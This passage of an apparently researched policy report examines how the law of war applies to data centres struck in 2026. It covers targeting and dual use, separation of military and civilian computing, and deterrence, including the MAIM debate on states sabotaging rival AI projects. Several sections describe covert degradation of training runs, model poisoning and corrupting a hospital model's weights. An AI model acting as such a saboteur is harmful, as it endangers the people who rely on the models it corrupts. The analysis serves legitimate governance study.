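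International judges have already rejected a similar defence at a preliminary stage. Russia said that the Ukrainian energy facilities it bombed supported the armed forces and military industry, but the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, Russia's top general. According to an Associated Press report on WTOP, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes targeted civilian objects. They added that even where an installation may have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. A conviction requires a higher standard of proof, and the case concerned electricity, but the judges' reasoning could apply to data centres.

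Ukraine faces the same test. Zelensky said after the strike at Sasovo that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion", according to Help Net Security's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (2026). The Protocol forbids its parties to attack civilian objects as reprisals, so Russia's earlier strikes cannot justify a Ukrainian strike on a civilian site. But an attack made in retaliation is still lawful if it targets a valid military objective and follows the other rules. An article on reprisals in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* explains that such an attack is not a reprisal.

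Yandex's three sites therefore need separate assessments:

- Sasovo stands in the grounds of a machine-tool maker that supplies arms companies. If the factory was a military objective and Ukraine aimed at it, damage to the data centre would count as civilian harm on both views of dual-use objects, provided that the data centre was a separate building with no military use of its own.
- For Kaluga and Vladimir, the argument has to rest on what the data centres themselves did. Ukraine reportedly wanted to disrupt military planning and communications, which would be a valid aim if those services ran there. The published accounts do not identify any that did.

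Yandex used the supercomputers to develop its own AI model, and their ability to run military software would not be enough to make the data centre a lawful target. Slowing Russia's progress in AI is also too general an aim to count as a definite military advantage.

Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI thinks the Yandex strikes probably violated the law of armed conflict. Mačák is more cautious. He set out the two conditions and said that storing military intelligence or running military AI could satisfy them, as Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes* also reports. On the public evidence, the legal case for the strikes at Kaluga and Vladimir is weak, but Ukraine may know more about who used the sites than it has disclosed.

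Sberbank's site in Saratov was still under construction, so whether it was a lawful target depended mainly on its intended use. Ukraine would have needed evidence that Russia's armed forces were going to use it, not just speculation that a state-controlled bank might one day help them. VKontakte's data centre could be a lawful target if it served the armed forces, but not merely because it ran Russia's largest social network.

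### Whether data are an object

Burning a land registry's paper files destroys a civilian object, but it is unclear whether deleting the same records from a server that keeps working destroys anything the Protocol calls an object. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) reports that this question arose often in Ukraine, where Russian attackers have used more than 15 types of "wiper", malware that destroys data and systems.

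On the narrow view, an object has to be tangible. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports this as the majority view of its experts. Lawyers who favour a broader reading point out that deleting a country's pension records can hurt civilians more than destroying an office. They argue that protection should not depend on whether the records are on paper.

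The broad reading, which treats all data as objects, can also protect data that few people would think of protecting. *Scenario 12*, an exercise from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), considers military data, essential civilian data and enemy propaganda. Under the broad reading, military data may be a lawful target and pension records are civilian. Propaganda would usually be civilian too, because it makes no effective contribution to military action, so an army that deleted it might be breaking the law. The ICRC avoids part of this problem by concentrating on essential civilian data, such as medical, tax and bank records.

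Whether data count as objects also affects how lawyers assess physical strikes. A clinic that kept its records only in Amazon's burned UAE zone has lost them permanently. That loss may count as civilian damage in itself if data are objects, but otherwise only its consequences count, such as a doctor giving a patient the wrong drug. UNIDIR warns that treating data as objects could also make military data a lawful target in their own right, and an army might then justify bombing part of a shared building to destroy them.

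### When a cyber operation is an attack

Most targeting rules apply only to "attacks", which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence". A cyber operation that causes death, injury or physical damage counts as an attack. States disagree about operations that only stop a system from working, and CCDCOE's *Military objectives* notes that they disagree most sharply about operations that only manipulate data. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) examines the consequences of these differences.

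Israel has said that an attack requires expected physical damage or injury. France counts an operation as an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily. These positions lead to different results for four operations against the same AI provider:

- An intruder shuts off the cooling and disables the safety controls, and the chips burn. This is an attack on both views.
- Malware erases the control plane, and customers lose service for a week. France would call this an attack and Israel probably would not.
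- A spy copies the weights, and the service continues. This is not an attack on either view.
- A saboteur changes the weights so that a hospital's assistant recommends fatal doses. This is an attack on both views if the saboteur expected deaths.

A subtler change to the weights, which made the assistant slightly less accurate without endangering anyone, would be harder to classify. The service would still run, and if weights are only data, no object would have been damaged. This is a serious gap for shared AI infrastructure because a state could corrupt a widely used civilian model and argue that it had not attacked anything. Other rules, such as the ban on interfering in another state's internal affairs, might still forbid the operation.

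A narrow definition of attack can also have a humane effect. If armed forces may disable a military service by cyber means without meeting every targeting rule, they have a reason to prefer that to bombing it. But the same definition allows them to disable civilian services, so it helps civilians only when the armed forces would otherwise have used a bomb.

### The people who work there

Engineers, cleaners and guards at a data centre are normally civilians, even if the building is a military objective. Working there does not make them lawful targets, and an attacker must take their expected deaths and injuries into account. They lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR leaves open whether helping to operate a dual-use data centre could count as direct participation.

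The ICRC's guidance gives three criteria for direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or protected people or property, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be specifically designed to do so in support of one side and to the detriment of the other. The last criterion concerns the act's purpose, not the person's state of mind. A technician who repairs a cooling pump for all the building's customers would not meet these criteria. An engineer who adjusts a targeting system during an operation so that it can select the next target might. Someone who helped to train a general model months earlier almost certainly would not, because too many later decisions separate the training from any particular strike.

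The distinction will become harder to apply if armies need company engineers near the front to maintain AI systems, which UNIDIR considers possible in the foreseeable future. Those engineers would also be at greater risk from lawful attacks on the soldiers and equipment around them.

An attacker can reduce the danger to staff by striking at night or giving a warning. The Protocol requires an effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. A warning would let workers leave and customers copy their data, but it would also let an army copy its own, which gives an attacker that wants to destroy stored data a military reason not to warn. An attacker that wants to destroy the chips has less reason to withhold a warning, because nobody can move thousands of chips at short notice.

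## Defenders' duties and proposals for special protection

An army that runs its targeting software in a shared data centre endangers everyone else who uses the building. An attacker must take those people into account, and so must the government whose army put the software there. Additional Protocol I requires each side in a war to protect the civilians under its control from the effects of enemy attacks.

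### What Article 58 requires

Article 58 of the Protocol lists three duties, which apply "to the maximum extent feasible". A party to a conflict must try to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, must avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and must take any other precautions civilians need. Customary law contains similar duties, which bind Iran, Israel and the United States as well.

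To apply these duties to a data centre, a government could move a hospital's records out of a building the army uses, or move the army's servers out of the city. Other precautions include fire barriers and shelters for staff. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* suggests backing up important civilian data and separating military from civilian networks.

When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A government may therefore consider a precaution's military drawbacks. Keeping a second copy of a hospital's records is nearly always feasible, but buying the army its own scarce AI chips may not be.

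The defender's duty to take precautions is hard to enforce because the International Criminal Court's statute makes it a war crime to use civilians as human shields, but not merely to fail to take precautions. An army that rents a commercial cloud because it works well is not using the other customers as shields unless it also intends their presence to deter an attack. Even if the defender fails in its duty, the attacker is still bound by its own obligations, including the rule of proportionality.

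Responsibility is also unclear when one state's army uses a data centre in another state. Nobody has shown publicly that American forces ran AI at Amazon's sites in the UAE, but if they did, the UAE could have restricted such use and the United States could have moved the work elsewhere. UNIDIR says that states and technology companies still need to settle who should take which precautions.

### Whether the duty applies in peacetime

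Article 58 addresses "the Parties to the conflict", so, read literally, it applies only once fighting begins, when it is too late to choose a better site for a data centre. The ICRC's official commentary on the Protocol therefore says governments should consider in peacetime where to put military objectives. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) also stress in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about location and protection may determine the risk to civilians. Zhou (2026) recommends in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* that states clarify in peacetime when military use would make civilian infrastructure a military objective.

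Even under the literal reading, a government still has a lot to do, because software is easier to move than a barracks. Most of Amazon's customers in Bahrain left within about a month. An army could move its work out of a shared building just as quickly if it had somewhere to send it. A government that spent years expecting a war and prepared no alternative would have a weak case for calling separation infeasible.

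### Three armies in commercial clouds

The Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, awarded in December 2022, lets the US armed forces buy computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle at every level of secrecy. Pentagon security rules already require physical separation from the public's systems for classified work and for the more sensitive unclassified work. But those rules exist to protect secrets, so a dedicated rack can satisfy one even in a building full of civilian racks.

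Project Nimbus is a 2021 contract under which Amazon and Google provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including the armed forces. It is worth $1.2 billion, according to Mor and Kaushik in *When data centres become targets of war*. The companies built data centres in Israel for the project, which keeps the data under Israeli law but places military and civilian computing close together in a small, densely populated country. The contract reportedly also bars the companies from refusing service to particular government bodies, so they could not separate military from civilian computing on their own initiative.

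In September 2025 Microsoft said it had disabled some services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported in August that the unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft said it had found evidence for parts of that report. Just Security dates the cut-off to October. Microsoft acted because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, not because the unit's files put other customers in danger.

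The case shows that a provider may know little about its military customers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. Such records can show that an army is storing a great deal, but not necessarily what it stores or why. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the files to Amazon, which would have shifted some of the danger from Microsoft's customers to Amazon's.

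### What separation could mean and what it costs

The ICRC's July 2026 working paper *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* asks states to separate military from civilian infrastructure, physically or technically, as far as feasible. UNIDIR leaves open whether the law already requires physical separation. A government could separate military and civilian infrastructure at any of four levels.

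| What the army has to itself | Benefit to civilians | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | A cyber operation can disable the army's machines alone, but a missile would still burn the rest | Spare capacity that others cannot use |
| Buildings | Civilian buildings on the same campus do not become military objectives | Separate power, cooling and guards |
| Regions | Fires and power cuts at the army's site do not reach civilian sites | New sites, and longer delays for some users |
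| Providers | An enemy cannot cite a military contract as a reason to attack the public's cloud | Loss of the commercial companies' scale, staff and software |

Sharing saves money because customers rarely all need their maximum capacity at once. Take again the building where an army uses 50 racks and civilians use 950. Suppose these are averages, that the army's demand has a standard deviation of 20 racks and the civilians' a standard deviation of 60, and that the two vary independently. An operator that wants capacity three standard deviations above the average needs

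Separate: (50 + 3 × 20) + (950 + 3 × 60) = 1,240 racks

Shared: 1,000 + 3 × √(20² + 60²) ≈ 1,190 racks

Separation therefore takes 50 more racks, an increase of about 4 percent, which costs $10 million at $200,000 a rack. The increase is much larger for the army, which needs 110 racks of its own but adds only 60 to a shared building, since the civilians need 1,130 anyway. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why an army may resist a change that costs the country as a whole fairly little. They exclude the cost of a new building and of a second site for backups.

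Separate buildings are probably the most worthwhile of the four, because they change what an attacker may lawfully hit under both the American and the Red Cross views of dual-use objects. The operator would have to separate the supporting equipment too. If one substation feeds the whole campus, the enemy may treat it as a military objective, and striking it would cut power to the civilian buildings as well as the army's. A shared control plane would let a cyberattack spread between the military and civilian systems.

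The main military objection to separate sites is that they are easier to find and destroy. Commercial clouds also offer newer tools. According to Just Security, Israel's armed forces found that commercial providers' AI gave them "significant operational effectiveness" compared with the government's own systems. A small country at war may reasonably decide that it cannot give up these tools. It could still move its intelligence and targeting systems to separate buildings and leave routine personnel records in the ordinary cloud, where they are unlikely to make a building a target.

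### Treating data centres as off limits

SMEX, a Beirut digital rights group, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets. Its director, Mohamad Najem, compares them to the electric grid and sewage systems. A complete ban on attacks would be easy to teach and would spare commanders difficult judgements about who uses a building.

A ban on attacking data centres would also benefit any army that hid its command systems among civilian servers. An army under attack would have little reason to obey a rule that protected the computers used to target its soldiers. SMEX responds by calling for a "firewall" between military and civilian uses, which governments would impose by regulation and operators by their own policies. With that condition, the proposal amounts to a demand for separation, in which data centres would be off limits because armies no longer used them.

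Someone would then have to verify that military customers had left. Inspectors could not read encrypted workloads, and the operator may not know what its customers are running. Checking each building's customer list and excluding military ones would be more practical, although an army could still rent space through a front company. A sincere operator could reduce the danger to its other customers this way, but it could not prove to an enemy that no military customers remained.

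Some critics doubt that any legal rule would matter. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Iran and Russia as unlikely to respect the distinction between industry and combatants. The 2026 strikes support that view. A clearer rule could still make later prosecutions easier and restrain states that do take legal advice.

### A rule like the one for dams and nuclear power stations

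Article 56 of the Protocol gives extra protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. An army may not attack one, even if it is a military objective, when the attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear power station loses this protection only if it gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

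Official support for a similar rule on data centres is still indirect. In 2024 an international Red Cross conference called on warring parties to protect critical infrastructure that serves several states. The resolution, which the ICRC reproduces in its casebook, lists undersea cables and satellite networks as examples of essential internet infrastructure. The ICRC's July 2026 paper adds data centres to these examples when it describes the threats. But neither text proposes the near-immunity that Article 56 gives.

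An important weakness in the comparison with dams is that a broken dam kills people downstream directly, while a destroyed data centre harms people only through the services they lose. Good backups can prevent most of that harm. The services also range from vital ones, such as ambulance dispatch, to trivial ones, such as video streaming, and a rule that covered every data centre would give them all the same protection.

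Supporters could answer by limiting the rule to sites whose loss would probably kill many people, and by copying the exception for direct military support. Suppose such a site also runs an army's targeting software. An attacker could bomb it only if no other method, such as a cyber operation against the army's servers, could end the support. If the army used the site only to schedule truck repairs, the attacker would have to leave it alone. For a few vital sites, this would be stricter than the present rules, without giving an army complete immunity.

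States may not agree to such a proposal. The United States does not accept Article 56 as customary law, and the existing rule has a poor record. Russia, which is bound by the Protocol, seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in 2022, and fighting has repeatedly endangered it. In 2023 the Kakhovka dam collapsed while Russian forces controlled it. Ukraine blames Russia, which denies responsibility.

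### A digital emblem for medical and humanitarian systems

In 1863 an international conference in Geneva adopted a red cross on a white background to mark medical services in war. The ICRC's *Conceive, standardize, integrate* (2024) explains that the design had to be simple partly so that people could reproduce it quickly with whatever they had. The ICRC is now developing a digital equivalent, which would show hackers that a computer belongs to a hospital or an aid organisation.

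A digital red cross needs a signature because anyone can copy an image onto a server. In one design, the hospital's computer publishes a short signed statement that it has protected status, and a government or another recognised authority signs the key that the hospital used. An attacker's software reads the statement, checks both signatures and, if they are valid, does not attack the computer. The check has to look like ordinary internet traffic, because attackers would not run a check that revealed them. Automated attack programs could run it on every machine they reach, if their operators told them to.

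The emblem would mainly prevent mistakes, since the law already protects hospitals whether or not they display it. This could be valuable in a shared cloud, where a hospital's virtual machine may look exactly like its neighbours.

Critics worry most that marking hospitals would help attackers. A criminal gang could search for the emblem to find victims likely to pay a ransom. One reply is that most hospitals are already easy to find by their names and web addresses. Participation would also be voluntary, so a hospital that felt safer without the emblem could remove it. These arguments are fair for a well-known hospital but weaker for a small aid group trying to stay unnoticed.

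An army could also put a false emblem on its own server. The signatures would show who had approved the emblem, and the authority could withdraw its approval, but the signatures could not prove what the server was doing. The emblem also would not protect a building from missiles, because a drone crew attacking the building would not see it. Marking the whole building would be dishonest if an army used part of it.

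### A political commitment between states

Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched the Global IHL Initiative with the ICRC in 2024 to renew governments' commitment to the law of armed conflict. It had 118 member states in mid-August 2026, according to its *Humanity in war*, and 127 by 3 November, according to Arab News' *Red Cross chief urges international law respect amid rampant abuses*. One of its seven working groups deals with information technology in war. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico and Switzerland run that group with the ICRC, and the group published a first draft of its guidance in April.

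The ICRC's *Joint statement on the Global Initiative to galvanize political commitment* (2026) calls for renewed respect for the rules of war. The initiative's six founding states and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, made the statement on 23 September and urged governments to attend a conference in Jordan on 7 December. Jordan's foreign minister, Ayman Safadi, said the conference would issue a short political declaration, according to Shorouk News.

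In November the initiative released practical guidance urging states to make sure that new technologies strengthen the protection of civilians. The ICRC announced the guidance in *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026), before a meeting in Geneva. Spoljaric told the meeting, "We don't need stricter rules", and asked for political commitment to the existing ones. Switzerland's state secretary, Alexandre Fasel, called for concrete results (Blick, *La Suisse réclame des actes concrets pour préserver les civils en guerre*). Neither news report mentions a state promising to move military work out of commercial data centres.

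For shared data centres, the ICRC has mainly asked states to apply existing law and separate military from civilian use, but it wants new law for autonomous weapons. Spoljaric told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control, according to the ICRC (2026). The Egyptian outlet El Balad reports that she asked for binding international rules and noted that a conference in Geneva the week before had ended without a clear mandate to negotiate them.

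States can agree on a political declaration faster than on a treaty, but it is not binding, and the states most likely to bomb data centres can refuse to sign it or sign and ignore it. Supporters reply that a declaration can still change military manuals and purchasing rules. It is more likely to do so if it contains promises that others can check, rather than only general support for the law.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of those installations every January since 1992, despite repeated fighting. Two hostile states could similarly exchange lists of data centres that do no military work. The lists would reveal little about where the buildings are, because large data centres are easy to see from space, but each state would look for the other's military systems at the unlisted sites. A state could make its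 military sites harder to identify by leaving some civilian sites off the list too, but those civilian sites would then go without the promised protection.

A side could also lie about the sites it lists. If its army secretly used one of them and the enemy found out, the enemy would have reason to distrust every other entry. This gives each side some incentive to be honest, though perhaps not enough in a war it fears losing.

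### Critical-infrastructure rules in Britain and the EU

Governments can require many of the same precautions in peacetime through ordinary regulation. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gave operators closer support from the government and its security agencies during serious incidents. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to impose security and incident-reporting duties on data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts for sites that serve only their owner.

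The EU's NIS2 directive covers cloud providers and data-centre companies. They must manage risks to their systems and the systems' physical surroundings. They must also send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Another directive covers the physical resilience of critical organisations, but most of its duties do not apply to digital infrastructure, which the EU left to NIS2. Member states can go further in their own laws.

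Designating a building as critical infrastructure does not change its status in war, and an official list may help an enemy identify the most important sites. Jain (2026), in *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield*, notes that India already treats data centres with sensitive workloads as critical infrastructure, but that this designation alone cannot protect them from drones.

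Regulation can do more about unnoticed dependence. According to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026), many companies affected by the March strikes had no significant business in the Middle East and did not know that their work ran there. A regulator could require providers to tell customers where their work runs and whether armed forces use the same building. Armed forces would object to the second disclosure, so a provider might instead offer buildings guaranteed to have no military customers.

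### The UN norms on state conduct online

In 2015 UN member states endorsed 11 voluntary norms for state behavior online in peacetime. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. Under others, they should protect their own critical infrastructure, help other states whose infrastructure is under attack, and keep supply chains secure.

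These norms fit several threats to shared AI systems better than the law of armed conflict does. A state that secretly corrupted a widely used civilian model in peacetime could go against them even if nobody would call the act an armed attack. But each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, and the norm against damage barely addresses an intruder who only gains access and waits, as Volt Typhoon apparently did. The norms also cover only cyber operations, not drone strikes.

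A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, took over these discussions in 2026. In July the ICRC asked the forum's working groups to look at better protection for civilian digital infrastructure, including data centres that military operations may endanger, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*. The forum can help states agree on how existing rules apply to shared clouds, but it has no power to inspect a data centre or punish a state that attacks one.

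## Deterrence and threats to sabotage rival AI projects

The UN forum cannot punish a state that attacks another's data centres, but fear of the consequences may still deter an attack. A state may expect the attack to achieve little (deterrence by denial) or expect the victim to retaliate (deterrence by punishment).

### Denial and punishment applied to data centres

Let B be what an attacker gains by disabling a data centre, q the chance of success and c the cost of the attack. Let a be the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, and R the harm the retaliation does. The attack pays when

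q × B > c + a × R

Denial lowers q or B, and punishment raises a or R. Suppose an attack costs $10 million, has an 80 percent chance of success (q) and would be worth $500 million to a hostile state (B). Its expected gain before costs is $400 million. If spare capacity abroad cut B to $50 million and shelters cut q to 20 percent, the expected gain would fall to $10 million, equal to the cost of the attack.

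The victim's government could instead threaten retaliation that would cost the attacker $1 billion. If the attacker saw a 50 percent chance of retaliation, the expected cost of attacking would be $510 million and the attack would not pay. But if the attacker could reduce that chance to 10 percent by striking secretly, the expected cost would fall to $110 million and the threat would not deter the attack.

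Amazon can practise denial by copying its customers' data abroad, but only a government can credibly threaten Iran. Unlike threats, backups also help after a fire or a botched update. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, draws on earlier work on deterrence to argue that credible denial tends to be more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate.

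### The MAIM argument

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang apply deterrence to the building of AI. Here a state threatens a rival's data centres to stop the rival from developing superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The argument has four premises:

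1. A rival's decisive lead in AI would be intolerable.
2. Other states could see it coming in time.
3. Sabotage would work.
4. Every state would therefore hold back from a bid for dominance.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and build their own successors. Research in which AI only assists people does not count.

A state that detected a dangerous project would climb a ladder of responses:

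1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is doing.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on the project.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Starting with the mildest steps on an escalation ladder gives the rival a chance to back down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default between states, and its ladder also includes model poisoning and the destruction of chip supply chains. It notes that the threat of sabotage alone might make countries police themselves.

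Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states agree on an escalation ladder and let each other inspect their data centres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that they also recommend building data centres far from cities, where a strike could avoid killing civilians.

The AI policy analysts Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is not always clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. In a reply below the essay, a defender of MAIM accepted that the MAIM paper could have been clearer. The defender argued that states already have the means and the motive to cripple each other's projects, and that they should keep it that way as the technology changes.

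### Would a rival's lead be intolerable?

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. It adds that Russia would not rely on an American promise to use such a system peacefully. A developer might also lose control of the system, which would threaten the developer's allies as much as its enemies.

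Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state would get far enough ahead. They put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, and think China could probably steal an American model's weights. Even without the best AI, a country could also protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate.

The usual reply is that a short delay can become a large gap if progress accelerates. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the prospect of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

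Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, expects a slower and less even transition. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he predicts that AI will reach superhuman levels in some fields long before others, and that new discoveries will still need testing and new weapons factories to build them. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts also expect a gradual contest. He concedes, though, that perceptions matter as much as reality. A government that wrongly feared sudden defeat could still order an attack.

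### Could other states see it in time?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger because a missile launch is visible and cannot be mistaken for building a missile, but AI research advances in small steps. If a company's models do 60 percent of its research this year and 70 percent next year, it is hard to say when a rival should act. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes so little at a time that no single step justifies a response.

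MIRI also warns that a recursion might move too fast for others to detect and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months or years. They add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence that the threat works, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

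Even a precise line would be useless if nobody could tell when a state had crossed it. Chips and buildings are visible, but according to AI Frontiers they are unreliable signs of what a project has achieved. A developer can improve a finished model by training it further or giving it better tools, without constructing a new building that satellites could photograph.

Secret projects would be harder still to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect improvements in distributed training to let many data centres share a single training run. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could then supply a run on 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the few factories that make them, since hidden data centres may be hard to find. Inspectors could count the chips in declared sites and use cameras to check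 that none left.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat. A state could instead threaten unrelated targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail and could start the conflict that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to prevent. A better answer, which MIRI also favours, is to set the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of chips. Other states could monitor those more easily, but the rule would also restrict a lot of harmless AI.

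### Would sabotage stop a project?

A saboteur who ruins a training run destroys only the work done since the last good checkpoint. MIRI also points to Stuxnet, malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, which it says probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips belong to different companies and are spread across many sites, so a single piece of malware may not affect a much larger share of them.

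If an attack permanently destroys a fraction s of a project's chips and the project needs T more months, it will now take about

T / (1 − s)

months. Losing 11 percent of the chips would extend a 12-month project to about 13.5 months, and losing half would extend it to 24. The developer could shorten the delay by buying chips or taking them from other work.

MIRI's tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, fit this pattern. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but did not stop it. MIRI admits the sample is small. The results also depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

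Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. His objection is stronger against a plan to stop a country's whole AI industry than against a plan to stop one project that needs a few very large sites. Hendrycks and Khoja say that those sites use billions of dollars' worth of hardware and are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat. They also argue that a determined rival would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research even if nobody attacked.

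### Would the threat restrain everyone?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. The threat of sabotage may therefore give a country little reason to stop.

The size of the prize makes this worse. Let W be the value of winning the race, K the money and effort wasted if sabotage succeeds, and s the chance that it does. Compared with giving up, which has a value of zero here, racing pays when

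(1 − s) × W > s × K

If a state would gain 20 times as much from winning the AI race (W) as it would lose from having its project sabotaged (K), sabotage must succeed more than 95 percent of the time to deter it. A threat of wider punishment that raised K to equal W would reduce that figure to 50 percent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) therefore expects Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to drift from denial towards punishment, with a higher risk of war. MIRI adds that risk-averse leaders might give up at a lower sabotage success rate than this calculation implies.

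Hendrycks and Khoja make a more modest claim for MAIM, which is easier to defend than the claim that no state would dare try. They think MAIM is useful even if a rival keeps racing, because the threats could steer the rival away from the riskiest methods, and a refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They describe MAIM as a temporary arrangement, to last some years until states can build one with better verification.

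### Escalation and the incentive to strike first

An attack on a data centre could start a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China believed the United States might respond this way, it might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and its threat of sabotage would lose credibility.

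Waiting is also dangerous for a state that fears its rival. Mazarr points out that a country that reached superintelligence could then prevent the attack meant to stop it. The other side therefore has a reason to strike early, while its evidence is still poor. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a rival has crossed the line this year. Spies would notice a real crossing 90 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time if there were none. The chance that an alarm is real is then

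(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27 percent

Nearly three in four strikes would hit a project that had not crossed the line. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever real crossings are much rarer than innocent activity that resembles them. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. Russia, for example, might choose war if it could neither steal nor disrupt a rival's best AI. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections would make mistakes less likely. The argument is convincing for talks and inspections, which would help under almost any policy, but less convincing for a public doctrine of attacking first, which could make each side read the other's preparations as the start of an attack.

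MAIM differs from Cold War deterrence, in which each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither gained by starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a doctrine of pre-emption, and say that it therefore does not need a guaranteed second strike or even proof of who carried out the sabotage. But a victim that does not know who sabotaged it may retaliate against the wrong country.

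### Two models of the race

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the contest between the United States and China as a game. Its simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. Invented numbers show how this works, with the American payoff first:

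| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| The United States refrains | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| The United States sabotages | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

RAND's later versions add repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and sudden "wonder weapons". Repetition can rescue cooperation, because a side that sabotages today loses the other's restraint tomorrow. Let δ be the chance that the game continues for another round. If sabotage by either side ends cooperation for good, both do better to refrain when

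δ ≥ (5 − 4) / (5 − 2) = 1/3

If a breakthrough raises the payoff from sabotaging a restrained rival from 5 to 20, the required chance rises to 16/18, or about 89 percent. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when one side believes the race is about to end, which is also when MAIM would most depend on it.

*AI Sovereignty* uses feedback loops instead of payoffs. In its model, a shortage of chips, electricity or water prompts a country to invest in new supplies, but each takes a different amount of time to arrive, and a rival can choose which to attack. This suggests that a saboteur would target the input that takes longest to replace, which might be an electrical transformer rather than a chip. The model does not cover data poisoning.

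Neither model shows that sabotage will happen. RAND's result depends on the payoffs its author assigned, and *AI Sovereignty* assumes that AI becomes an instrument of national power.

### What the strikes of 2026 show about deterrence

The 2026 strikes support part of the claim that sabotage would work, because a few drones put large sites out of service for months. But the attackers were not trying to stop a race to superintelligence, and Russian reports suggest that Yandex's supercomputers survived and were moved to new buildings. If so, the strikes on Yandex delayed its AI work but did not end it.

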